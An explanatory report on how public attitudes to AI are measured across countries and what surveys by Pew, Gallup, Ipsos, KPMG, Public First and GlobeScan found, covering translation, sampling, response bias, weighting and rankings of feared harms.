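A translator has to preserve a word's strength as well as its basic meaning. English speakers who are "excited" about AI are usually looking forward to something. The German *aufgeregt* can mean excited or nervous, so a survey that uses it may count some anxious Germans as excited. *Begeistert* is closer to "enthusiastic", so using it may exclude people who are mildly pleased. Either choice can change the German figure even if Germans and English speakers hold the same opinions.

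Pollsters often check a translation by having a second person translate it back. This catches plain errors but can miss differences in meaning. For example, a Chinese translation of a question about "AI safety" uses the word *anquan*, which also means security, and the second translator may reasonably turn it back into "AI safety". The two English versions match, but a Chinese respondent may have been thinking about hackers or national security. Cognitive interviews are better at finding such problems, because the interviewer asks respondents what the word brought to mind.

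A survey's languages also determine who can take part. The Pew Research Center interviews its American panel in English and Spanish, which leaves out immigrants who speak neither well. In a country with dozens of widely spoken languages, offering only two would exclude many more people.

### Finding respondents

For a probability sample, a pollster might draw addresses at random from a national list. Many companies instead use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. If anyone can join, the pollster doesn't know each person's chance of selection, and some members may click through the questions carelessly to collect the reward. In an extreme case described by Roser, 20 percent of Americans under 30 on such a panel agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked the same question on a panel it had recruited at random, it found 3 percent.

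Random recruitment is unusual in research on AI. Among 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had information, 18 percent used probability samples. Another 39 percent used quotas or adjustments to make their samples more representative, and 43 percent recruited people online without either.

Online panels represent the public less well in middle-income countries, where fewer people have a reliable internet connection, a suitable device and time to fill in questionnaires. Those who do are more likely to live in cities and have more schooling. Panel companies also advertise on websites that these people visit, and may not offer the survey in less widely spoken languages. The same method reaches a broader public in rich countries where nearly everyone is online.

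Suppose that two countries have identical populations, in which 40 percent of adults are educated city-dwellers. Of these, 80 percent welcome AI, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, so the true figure in both countries is 62 percent. A survey panel that reflects the population in the first country gives 62 percent, but a panel in the second country that is 90 percent educated city-dwellers gives 77 percent. The numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible because Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, although some of them also worry more about particular risks.

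Surveys that avoid this problem often use different methods in different countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 of them and visited people in ten, while Australians and Americans answered mainly online. The telephone countries are mostly high-income and the others mostly middle-income, so a gap between richer and poorer countries may come partly from the method. Pew also asked one sample of Americans some questions in March and a different sample others in June, so it left the United States out of some comparisons. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew again mixed telephone, face-to-face and online interviews that year.

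Even a single company may recruit respondents differently from country to country. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2025) drew its American respondents from a randomly recruited panel. Elsewhere it used ordinary online panels and river sampling, in which people are invited through links or advertisements while they browse the web. The next wave had the same design (Ipsos, 2026). The American figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the Indian ones, even though both groups answered the same questions online.

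The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes an even more varied survey of 60,458 adults in 61 countries. It used random samples in 26 countries and quota samples in 33, where the pollster fills targets for groups such as young women but doesn't select their members at random. Four of the samples were urban only. Covering so many countries is valuable, but a ranking of all 61 mixes differences of opinion with differences of method.

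### Answering

People may give an interviewer different answers than they would give in an anonymous online form. During a home visit, relatives or neighbours may be listening, and few people like to seem ignorant or backward in front of a stranger. Someone who privately finds AI useless may be more willing to say so online. Pew's interviewers visited homes mostly in middle-income countries, so this too could affect how those countries compare with richer ones.

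Fear of the authorities is a more serious problem. A respondent who suspects that officials will see the answers may praise the government, choose a neutral option or refuse to take part. The risk is greatest for questions about the state, such as an Ipsos question about whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and probably smaller for questions about chatbots. But if a government has made AI a national goal, even a complaint about AI can sound like a complaint about the government. If 30 percent of people in a country distrust its AI regulators and half of that group claims to trust them, measured trust will be 85 percent instead of 70.

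Researchers can estimate this bias with a list experiment. Half the sample sees three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same three, plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". If people in the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and those in the second with 2.1, about 60 percent must agree with the added statement, although nobody can tell which individuals do. If 85 percent express trust when asked directly, about 25 percent of the population seem to be hiding distrust. The method requires large samples and can't recover the opinions of people who were too afraid to take part.

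Some people also have a response style, a habit of answering that is independent of the question's content. One common habit is to agree with most statements, perhaps out of politeness or a wish to finish quickly. Let *p* be the share of people who really agree with a statement and *a* the share of the others who say that they agree anyway. The pollster then observes

observed agreement = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

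Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that "AI does more good than harm". In country A, 60 percent really agree and a tenth of the rest say they agree out of habit, so the survey records 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 64 percent agreement. In country B, 50 percent really agree and half of the rest say they agree out of habit, so the survey records 50 + 0.50 × 50 = 75 percent. Country B scores 11 points higher even though a larger share of people really agree in country A.

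The pollster can correct this by also asking about the opposite statement, "AI does more harm than good". If everyone truly holds one view or the other, and the habit of agreeing is equally strong for both statements, the observed agreement with the opposite is (1 − *p*) + *ap*. Adding the two observed shares gives 1 + *a*. In country B, 75 percent agree with each statement, so the sum is 1.5 and *a* is 0.5. In country A, the shares are 64 and 46 percent, so *a* is 0.1. Putting *a* into the first equation then gives the true figures, 50 percent in country B and 60 percent in country A.

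Real questions are rarely such exact opposites. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 65 percent of Indian respondents said AI products made them nervous and 65 percent said the products made them excited. In Japan, the figures were 29 and 46 percent. If nervousness and excitement were opposites, the Indian total of 130 percent would mean that *a* was 0.3, but the Japanese total of 75 percent would be impossible. Evidently, people can feel both or neither. According to Ipsos (2026), people under 35 are the age group most likely to be nervous and most likely to be excited. Percentages alone can't show whether Indians have more mixed feelings than the Japanese or are readier to agree with statements.

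### Weighting

Weighting corrects for groups that are too large or too small in a sample. If men make up half the population but 60 percent of respondents, each man counts as 0.83 of a person and each woman as 1.25. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* uses a more thorough method for the United States. Each panel member starts with a weight based on their probability of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights to match the population, adjusts them again for those who completed the survey, and trims the most extreme weights.

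The adjustment matters because so few people take part. In March 2025, 89 percent of the panel members whom Pew invited answered the survey, but the response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who answer have typical views. But if people who dislike technology avoid surveys at every age and level of education, weighting by age or education can't correct for their absence.

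Weighting also can't replace people who are missing altogether. A pollster can count the few villagers on an online panel more heavily, but they may have little in common with neighbours who have never used the internet. Countries also differ in the benchmarks available for weighting. Pew weights its American samples by past presidential vote, among other things, but a pollster in a country without free elections or with an outdated census can't do the equivalent.

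Pew's margin of error for the March survey, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, covers only chance differences between the people sampled and the whole population. It doesn't include errors from translation, wording or people's reluctance to answer honestly. Two countries' results can therefore differ by far more than the margin of error even if their people hold the same opinions.

Pollsters must also choose how to weight countries when they combine results. Across the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed, an average of 56 percent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. This average gives every country equal weight, so Singapore counts as much as India, which has more than 200 times as many people. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of the world's people who agree.

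### Testing whether countries use the same scale

Researchers can check for some of these problems if they ask several questions about the same attitude. They want measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing on the same scale in every group. For each question and each country, the usual model is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*.

Here *x* is a person's answer, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, and *η* (eta) is the attitude that the researcher can't observe directly, such as worry about AI. The loading *λ* (lambda) is how much the answer rises when *η* increases by one unit. The intercept *τ* (tau) is the expected answer when *η* is zero, and *ε* (epsilon) is random error.

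If *λ* is the same in every country, researchers can compare relationships, such as how much worry rises with each year of age. A higher *τ* adds the same amount to everyone's answer in a country, so it doesn't affect how answers rise with age. If *λ* were 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same relationship between age and worry would look twice as strong in the first.

To compare averages, researchers need equal *τ* as well. Suppose that *λ* is 0.8 in both countries and that people are equally worried, with an average *η* of 3. If *τ* is 0.5 in one country and 1.1 in the other, the average answers are 2.9 and 3.5, and the whole gap comes from *τ*. For example, if robots had recently replaced workers at a famous factory in the second country, people there might agree more readily that "AI will take many people's jobs" even if they were no more worried about AI in general.

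To test for invariance, researchers first let *λ* and *τ* vary between countries. They then require *λ* to be equal across countries, and finally *τ* as well, checking each time whether the model fits the answers much worse. If one statement is responsible for the worse fit, they can drop it or let its *τ* vary while keeping the others equal. A ranking based on a single question can't be tested this way, because a difference in averages could come from either the attitude or the intercept. The test also can't detect a habit of agreeing that raises the answers to all the statements equally, because the model counts it as a real difference in attitude. A good questionnaire therefore includes statements both for and against AI.

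Research on AI attitudes has done little to meet these demanding conditions. Dreksler and colleagues write that psychologists have developed scales with several questions, but surveys of the public have seldom used them. Many surveys use a single question to measure people's general attitude to AI, and researchers haven't systematically assessed whether such questions are valid and reliable. Dreksler and colleagues also knew of no study that had systematically compared answers to the different kinds of question.

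Their review draws partly on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023. About 88 percent of the questions were about what people know or believe, 4 percent about emotions and 7 percent about behaviour. Most of the studies were of American adults, and poorer countries were badly underrepresented. The database includes only questions in English, so it probably misses some research from elsewhere. Gallup's World Poll should improve the coverage of poorer countries, but Lau and Nugroho call it the first real test of whether Gallup's definition of AI produces comparable answers.

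Changes over time within one country can be easier to interpret than gaps between countries. If *τ* and *λ* stay the same, *τ* cancels out when the researcher subtracts the earlier average from the later one. But Dreksler and colleagues found few surveys that regularly repeat the same questions, and even those may change the wording slightly. In 2021 Pew asked Americans about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. It later asked simply about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and reported the results as one trend, as Roser notes. The technology people have in mind has also changed, since ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021.

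## How worried or hopeful people are about AI in different countries

People in rich countries, especially English-speaking ones, tend to be more worried about AI than people in poorer countries. Four large surveys from 2025 and 2026 support this, although they measured different things: whether concern outweighs excitement, which emotions people feel about AI, whether AI products make them nervous, and how much they trust AI.

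Two of the four surveys are the Pew and Gallup surveys that produced such different headlines in September 2026. The third is the AI Monitor, a yearly survey. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) summarises its fifth edition. The fourth, which covers the most countries, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

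| Survey | Countries | Date | Usual sample per country | Method | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37 | Interviews February to June 2026 | About 1,000 or more | Telephone, face-to-face or online, with national samples | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? |
| Gallup with Microsoft | 37, out of more than 140 planned | Results September 2026 | About 1,000 | Mostly telephone or face-to-face | Do you feel happy, sad, worried and so on about AI? (yes or no to each) |
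| Ipsos AI Monitor | 32 | Results June 2026 | About 500 or 1,000 | Online panels | Do products and services using AI make you excited? Do they make you nervous? (agree or disagree) |
| Melbourne and KPMG | 47 | Interviews November 2024 to January 2025 | About 1,000 (48,340 in all) | Online panels | How willing are you to rely on AI and share information with it? |

Pew and Gallup did not choose the same 37 countries. Pew's survey includes Germany and France, for example, but Gallup had no results from them by September. The interviewing was more similar than the results suggest, because Gallup also directed some of the fieldwork for Pew's spring 2026 survey, according to Pew's methodology. The different headlines are therefore more likely to come from the different questions than from the quality of the interviews.

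The Pew results were also several months old when they were published. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which seems to come from the same round of interviews, gives the dates as 8 February to 13 May. The American figures match those Pew collected from its American panel on 22–28 June (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Concern and excitement

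TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that across Pew's 37 countries, a median of 41 percent of people were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, which makes mixed feelings the most common response in a typical country. A median of 37 percent were more concerned than excited. Each median is the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking, so it describes a typical country and not the world's population.

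Concern was highest in Australia (53 percent), the United States (52), Brazil (52) and Canada (50), according to a Russian news report, APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Three of these four countries are rich and mainly English-speaking. In the United States, only 9 percent were mainly excited.

News reports disagree about which countries have more people who are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. APN lists Israel, where 29 percent were mainly excited, Ghana (27), Nigeria (25), South Korea (21) and Bangladesh (10). TechSpot lists only Israel. Both could be describing the same results correctly if the leads in the other four countries are too small to rule out chance. In a random sample of 1,000 people where about a fifth choose each answer, a lead of less than roughly four points could easily be due to chance.

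Even if more people in these countries are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, most did not say they were mainly excited. If 10 percent of Bangladeshis were mainly excited and fewer were mainly concerned, more than 80 percent gave another answer, such as feeling both equally or not knowing. More than 58 percent of South Koreans must also have given another answer. Israel has the best claim to be an optimistic country, but more than 70 percent of Israelis did not say they were mainly excited.

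Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which uses Pew's 2025 results, finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, and that other English-speaking countries are almost as sceptical as the United States. South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria, which have little in common in income, geography or politics, were among the least sceptical. The link between income and pessimism has large exceptions. South Korea and Israel are both rich, and Brazil, a middle-income country, was almost as concerned as Australia in 2026.

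### Jobs and inequality

Pew also asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot reports that in the median country, 46 percent expected fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more, 13 percent expected little difference and 25 percent weren't sure.

People in Australia and South Korea were the most likely to expect AI to cause job losses (76 percent each), followed by those in the United States (71), Greece (68), Canada and Britain (61 each) and France (60). Nigerians were roughly evenly divided, with 27 percent expecting AI to create jobs and 26 percent expecting it to destroy them. Nigeria was the only country where the first group was larger, but chance alone could produce a lead of four or five points in a sample of 1,000. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure".

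In all 37 countries, according to APN, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. The share who expected it to narrow the gap was below 10 percent in most countries and highest in Pakistan, at 24 percent. Few people in any country seem to believe the prediction of some AI executives that the technology will make societies more equal.

The figures for South Korea show how poorly one question about AI can predict the answers to another.

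| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | Mainly concerned about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | less than 21% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% |

South Koreans were as pessimistic as Australians about jobs and slightly more pessimistic about inequality, but Australians were at least two and a half times as likely to be mainly concerned. Since 76 percent of South Koreans expected fewer jobs and less than 21 percent were mainly concerned, at least 55 percent must have expected job losses without being mainly concerned. They may think that other people will lose their jobs, that cheaper services will make up for the losses, or that a country with a shrinking workforce can manage with fewer jobs. Pew's questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

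South Korea is a poor example of an optimistic country. It would look optimistic in a ranking based on Pew's question about daily life, but it would tie with Australia as the most pessimistic country in a ranking based on expected job losses.

### How much of the gap comes from people who aren't sure

The share of people who expect AI to cause job losses is much lower in most poorer countries, partly because more people there have no opinion. Over 35 percent in several middle-income countries told Pew they weren't sure how AI would affect jobs, compared with 14 percent in the United States. So a low figure for "fewer jobs" can mean that people are hopeful or that they don't know.

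To separate the two, one can leave out the unsure and calculate

share among people with an opinion = fewer ÷ (fewer + more + little difference).

In the United States, 71 percent expected fewer jobs, 5 percent expected more, and 10 percent expected little difference. Of the 86 percent who gave an opinion, 83 percent expected fewer jobs.

In Nigeria, 26 percent expected fewer jobs and 27 percent more. The other 47 percent expected little difference, weren't sure or didn't answer. The share expecting fewer jobs was 45 points lower in Nigeria than in the United States. Counting only people with an opinion narrows this gap most if none of the 47 percent had one. In that case, 49 percent of Nigerians with an opinion (26 ÷ 53) expected fewer jobs, and the gap would still be 34 points. If a more realistic 35 percent of Nigerians had no opinion, the Nigerian share would be 40 percent (26 ÷ 65).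 The gap would barely shrink, to 43 points, because leaving out the unsure raises the American share too.

Nigeria is an extreme case. In a hypothetical middle-income country where 38 percent expect fewer jobs and 36 percent aren't sure, 59 percent of those with an opinion (38 ÷ 64) expect fewer jobs. Excluding unsure respondents in both countries narrows the gap with the United States from 33 points to 23, so about 70 percent of it remains.

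The result is less certain when the same invented country is compared with France, where 60 percent expected fewer jobs. If 10 percent of the French had no opinion, 67 percent of the others expected losses, and the gap among people with an opinion would be 7 points instead of 22. If 20 percent had none, the French share would be 75 percent and the gap 16 points. Most of the difference between poorer countries and the most pessimistic rich ones therefore remains when the unsure are excluded, but they could account for more than half of it when the rich country is more typical.

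Pew's medians support a similar conclusion. The raw gap between the United States and the median for all 37 countries is 25 points. Among people with an opinion, it is between 15 and 21 points, depending on how one adjusts for the four medians adding up to only 93 percent.

The ratio of pessimists to optimists avoids the problem because it leaves out people who were unsure, and it varied widely between countries. About 14 Americans expected fewer jobs for every one who expected more, while in Nigeria the ratio was roughly one to one. Dividing the medians gives about five to one for a typical country.

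People who have an opinion may differ from people in the same country who don't. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure. Leaving out unsure respondents therefore means comparing a better-off part of the population in those countries with nearly the whole population of the United States. If everyone who was unsure came to expect job losses, the median country's figure would rise from 46 to 71 percent, the same as the American figure today.

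### What people feel about AI

Gallup asked people separately about each emotion, so a respondent could report being both happy and worried. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones everywhere except in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

Gallup's results contradict Pew's less than they seem to. Pew would count someone who is curious about AI but slightly more worried as mainly concerned, while Gallup would record one positive feeling and one negative. The two surveys also found similar attitudes in the United States, which was near the top for concern in Pew's survey and one of only three countries with mostly negative feelings in Gallup's.

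A country can rank high for worry in Gallup's survey and still be positive overall. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. But the United States was the only Western country among the 37 where negative feelings led. Gallup calls the combination of frequent AI use and high worry the "Paradox of the Worried West".

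Diego-Rosell's statement that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon" is too strong for the evidence so far. Egypt and the Palestinian territories are two of the three countries where negative feelings led, although Diego-Rosell suggests that stress from people's wider circumstances may have affected their answers. Pew also found that Brazilians were as concerned as Americans, and that South Koreans were among the most pessimistic about jobs. Gallup has published results for only about a quarter of the countries it plans to cover, and the ranking could change as it adds the rest.

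Across the countries Gallup surveyed, a median of 81 percent of people had heard of AI tools and 43 percent used them daily. Daily users were generally more positive about AI than others and more likely to expect it to improve the future. People also tended to feel more positive about AI in countries with more users, though the United States was an exception.

Hearing about AI seems to relate to worry differently than using it does. In Pew's survey, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more concerned about its effect on jobs, according to TechSpot. APN lists nine rich countries, including Japan, Germany, France and Australia, where more than half of respondents had heard or read a lot about AI. Only 48 percent of Americans and 47 percent of Canadians had. Yet Americans and Canadians were among the most concerned, so how much people hear about AI can't by itself explain how countries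 rank on concern.

The Ipsos results have a clearer regional pattern. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely on average to be excited about AI products and to think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and Ipsos notes that many people felt both.

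Brazil doesn't fit this pattern well. Ipsos describes Latin Americans as relatively excited, but 52 percent of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned. Both findings could be accurate, since Ipsos reports an average for the region and asks about products, which tends to make people think about personal convenience. Its online panels may also overrepresent educated city-dwellers.

The choice of question also matters in Southeast Asia. *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index that draws on Ipsos's surveys, lists the region's countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. Yet people in Thailand and the Philippines were more likely to tell Pew that they didn't know what AI would do to jobs than to expect either gains or losses. People can like AI products without having any view of the labour market in 20 years.

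Although people in richer countries were more nervous about AI, better-off people within countries were more likely to report a benefit from it. In the Ipsos survey, 70 percent of workers from high-income households said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60 percent from middle-income households and 54 percent from low-income ones. The difference between countries does not show that AI worries rich people more than poor people.

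### Trust in AI

The surveys differ most in what they mean by trust. Gallup asked only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Diego-Rosell pointed out to Gault that people might also want AI to be safe, fair and transparent, to protect their privacy, and to act in their interests. Someone who trusts a chatbot to give the right date for a battle may not trust it with medical records, and Gallup's question would measure only the first kind of trust.

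Daily users were more likely than others to trust AI's accuracy. Gallup can't tell whether using AI builds trust or people who already trust AI use it more, and both may be true. Some people who felt positive about AI still didn't trust its answers. They might expect AI to help doctors in ten years but doubt what a chatbot tells them today.

Ipsos (2026) reports that a strong majority across the countries in its AI Monitor, including two in three people under 35, agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. It is hard to know how much doubt this answer expresses, because it could come from someone who double-checks one answer in a hundred or from someone who thinks AI is usually wrong but uses it to save time.

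Gillespie and colleagues measured whether people were willing to trust an AI system, meaning to rely on its output and share information with it. Across the 47 countries, 66 percent of people used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to, compared with two in five in advanced economies. These categories roughly match middle-income and high-income countries.

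Both this study and the AI Monitor used online panels, which probably make people in poorer countries look more favourable to AI than they are. The gap in trust may therefore be smaller than it appears. The panels are unlikely to explain all of it, though, because Pew also found less concern in poorer countries, and it interviews people face to face in many of them.

People in poorer countries are more willing to use AI and rely on it, and they expect fewer bad effects on jobs, but none of the surveys shows that they consider it safer. Nobody asked them how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. People may also accept more risk when they expect great benefits.

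### Changes since 2025

Concern about AI has grown in some countries, but the change is harder to measure than the headline figures suggest. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, reported that a median of 34 percent of people across 25 countries were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. The median for concern was 37 percent in 2026, but Pew had surveyed 12 more countries by then. Adding several countries with high concern would raise the median even if nobody had changed their mind.

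Comparing the same country in both years is more reliable. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, reports that concern rose in Hungary, where about half of people expect AI to eliminate jobs. In the United States, concern rose from 50 to 52 percent and the share who were mainly excited fell from 10 to 9 percent, changes small enough that they could be due to chance.

Young people account for much of the recent growth in concern. APN reports that the change among them was especially noticeable in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Older people are still more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, but young people are more likely to expect job losses. The question about jobs covers the next 20 years, so it is more directly about the prospects of young people, who have more of their working lives ahead of them.

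Concern about AI in the United States rose sharply once and has changed little since. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were mainly concerned in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. The share reached 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in every survey since. Ipsos also found a sudden change in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change afterwards. Because the two pollsters used different questions and methods but found the same timing, it is unlikely that either one's wording produced the jump.

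People's expectations about particular effects of AI can change even when their overall concern is stable. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life rose by one point. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent, the share expecting little difference fell from 14 to 10 percent, and the share who weren't sure fell from 16 to 14 percent. Pew had previously asked about jobs only in the United States, so its surveys can't yet show whether the same has happened elsewhere.

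Optimism and anxiety can also grow together. Stanford HAI reports that the global share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share who felt nervous rose to 52 percent. Ipsos itself reported a 30-country average for benefits that was three points lower in 2025, possibly because the two averages cover different countries. That gap is almost as large as the four-point increase, so the trend is uncertain.

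The Melbourne researchers surveyed 17 countries in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again later. Between the two surveys, people in those countries came to trust AI less and worry about it more. This happened even though more of them were using AI, and frequent users tend to be the least worried within any single survey.

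## Which AI harms people in different countries rank first

People can become more worried about AI without changing which harm they rank first. Suppose people in one country rate their worry about job losses at 8 out of 10 and about faked videos at 7, while people in another give 4 and 5. The first country is more worried about both harms, but only the second ranks faked videos first. People who habitually give high ratings also look more worried than they are, but the habit doesn't change how they rank the harms.

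However, the order depends on which harms the pollster includes.

### How the list affects the ranking

In Britain, the harm people rank first can easily change from one survey to the next. In 2023 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people about the greatest risks AI poses to society for its report *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*. Job losses came first (45 percent), followed by a loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills (35 percent) and humans losing control of AI (34 percent). A year later the research firm Public First gave British adults a different list. They were most familiar with the risk of unemployment, but most worried about fake images or videos that hurt someone's reputation.

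A longer list can produce yet another order. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking study in which people rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came well ahead of the rest. The list has separate items for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and for gradually handing over decisions to AI, which many pollsters would combine as "loss of control".

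Splitting a survey item affects the ranking most when people can choose only one. If 30 percent fear loss of control most and 25 percent fear job losses most, loss of control ranks first. If the pollster splits loss of control into two items that get 15 percent each, job losses rank first, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Asking people to rate every item, as Clearer Thinking did, avoids this problem.

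A list written in one country may also leave out harms that matter in another. China's standards committee counts foreign export restrictions as an AI risk, but a British pollster probably wouldn't think of them. Comparing countries therefore requires a shared list written with people from several of them.

### Public First's poll of 15 countries

In June 2026 Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in eight advanced economies and seven emerging ones. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

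*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives a different impression. It reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, all of which Public First also polled. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Concern may have grown over the following year, but the wording could also explain part of the difference. "AI development" suggests what companies might build next, while "the use of AI" could mean a colleague using a chatbot.

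In the 15 countries Public First surveyed, the most common fears about AI included job losses, humans losing control of advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Zhang and Johnson don't give a percentage for each fear, so we can't tell from their account which came first or by how much. Still, if loss of control was among the most common fears in such varied countries, the worry extends beyond researchers and Californian companies.

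Americans ranked the harms differently. Their top concerns were misinformation, deepfakes (realistic faked images, video or audio) and job losses, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). Misinformation and deepfakes overlap, so Americans probably have two main worries, deception and work.

Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil's high ranking is surprising, given how concerned Brazilians were in Pew's survey the same year.

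American opinion of AI has worsened quickly. In 2024, 39 percent of Americans told Public First that AI would make society better and 34 percent that it would make society worse. In 2026, 31 percent said better and 40 percent said worse. Americans were more optimistic about their own lives, and those who expected AI to improve them still outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 5 points. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, the share who expected AI to make society better went from 4 points above the share who expected it to make society worse to 13 points below it in a single year.

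Some people worry about who controls the technology and the data. More than three-quarters of respondents considered it important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. A pollster who asks only about harms such as job losses and deepfakes would miss this concern.

### Job losses

The best international data on any AI harm is about job losses, and Lippert found pessimism about them across Pew's 37 countries. Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries what they expected in 2026. Overall, two-thirds thought AI would lead to many lost jobs in their country. The share ranged from 46 percent in Japan to 76 percent in Indonesia and Singapore. Overall, 43 percent thought AI would create many new jobs, so some people must have expected both.

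*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compares about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, interviewed from late 2022 to early 2026. On average, about 60 percent worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. Finland was near the bottom with roughly 43 percent, and the Philippines was near the top with 82 percent. Filipinos were mostly unsure about jobs in Pew's survey, so people can evidently worry about a loss without expecting it.

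The same researchers found that 57 percent of people would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. A larger share were counted as worried about job losses, but that may be because the questions used different scales. The researchers counted people as worried about jobs if they chose either of the two worried answers out of five, and as uncomfortable with cars or surgery if they chose 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they had also counted people who chose 4, driverless cars might have come first.

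The order also varied by country. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars, but not about robotic surgery. The Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable than most with both the cars and the surgery, although South Koreans are among the most pessimistic in the world about jobs. This suggests that South Koreans worry about employment but don't distrust machines in general.

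Bautista and colleagues estimate that only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. For a model like theirs, the usual formula is

share between countries = *v* / (*v* + π²/3).

Here *v* measures how much countries differ in the log-odds of being worried, and π²/3 (about 3.3) is the fixed amount of variation that the model assigns to individuals. If the share is 6 percent, *v* is about 0.21. If 60 percent of people are worried in an average country, then about 70 percent are worried in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 49 percent in a country one standard deviation below it. So even when the share is small, fairly ordinary countries can differ by about 20 points.

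### Young people in the United States and China

Public First's poll did not include China, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* points out. The research company GlobeScan included China in its online survey of 31,960 people in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025. Respondents rated possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from "very serious" to "not at all serious". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* compares the answers of Generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s onwards.

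| Country | Gen Z calling the dangers of AI "very serious" |
|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| India | 40% |
| Indonesia | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 30% |
| Nigeria | 28% |
| Germany | 24% |
| South Korea | 21% |
| China | 13% |
| Italy | 13% |
| Japan | 12% |

The gap between the United States and China is too large to be due to chance. The survey averaged almost 1,000 respondents per country. If a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the American figure and 4 for the Chinese one. The panels could still have attracted different kinds of young people in each country, and Chinese respondents may have been more reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

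China's figure is low, but young people in Italy and Japan gave almost the same answers, so political control can't be the whole explanation. India matched the United States even though Indians were among the most optimistic people in Public First's poll.

GlobeScan reports only the share who chose the strongest answer. If young Japanese people avoid the ends of a scale, they may choose "somewhat serious" where young Americans choose "very serious". Comparing AI with the other problems on GlobeScan's list would largely correct for this. If only 15 percent of young people in a country called any problem very serious, 13 percent for AI would be high.

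The question also leaves the dangers unspecified, so young Americans and young Indians may fear different things.

### Extinction and loss of control

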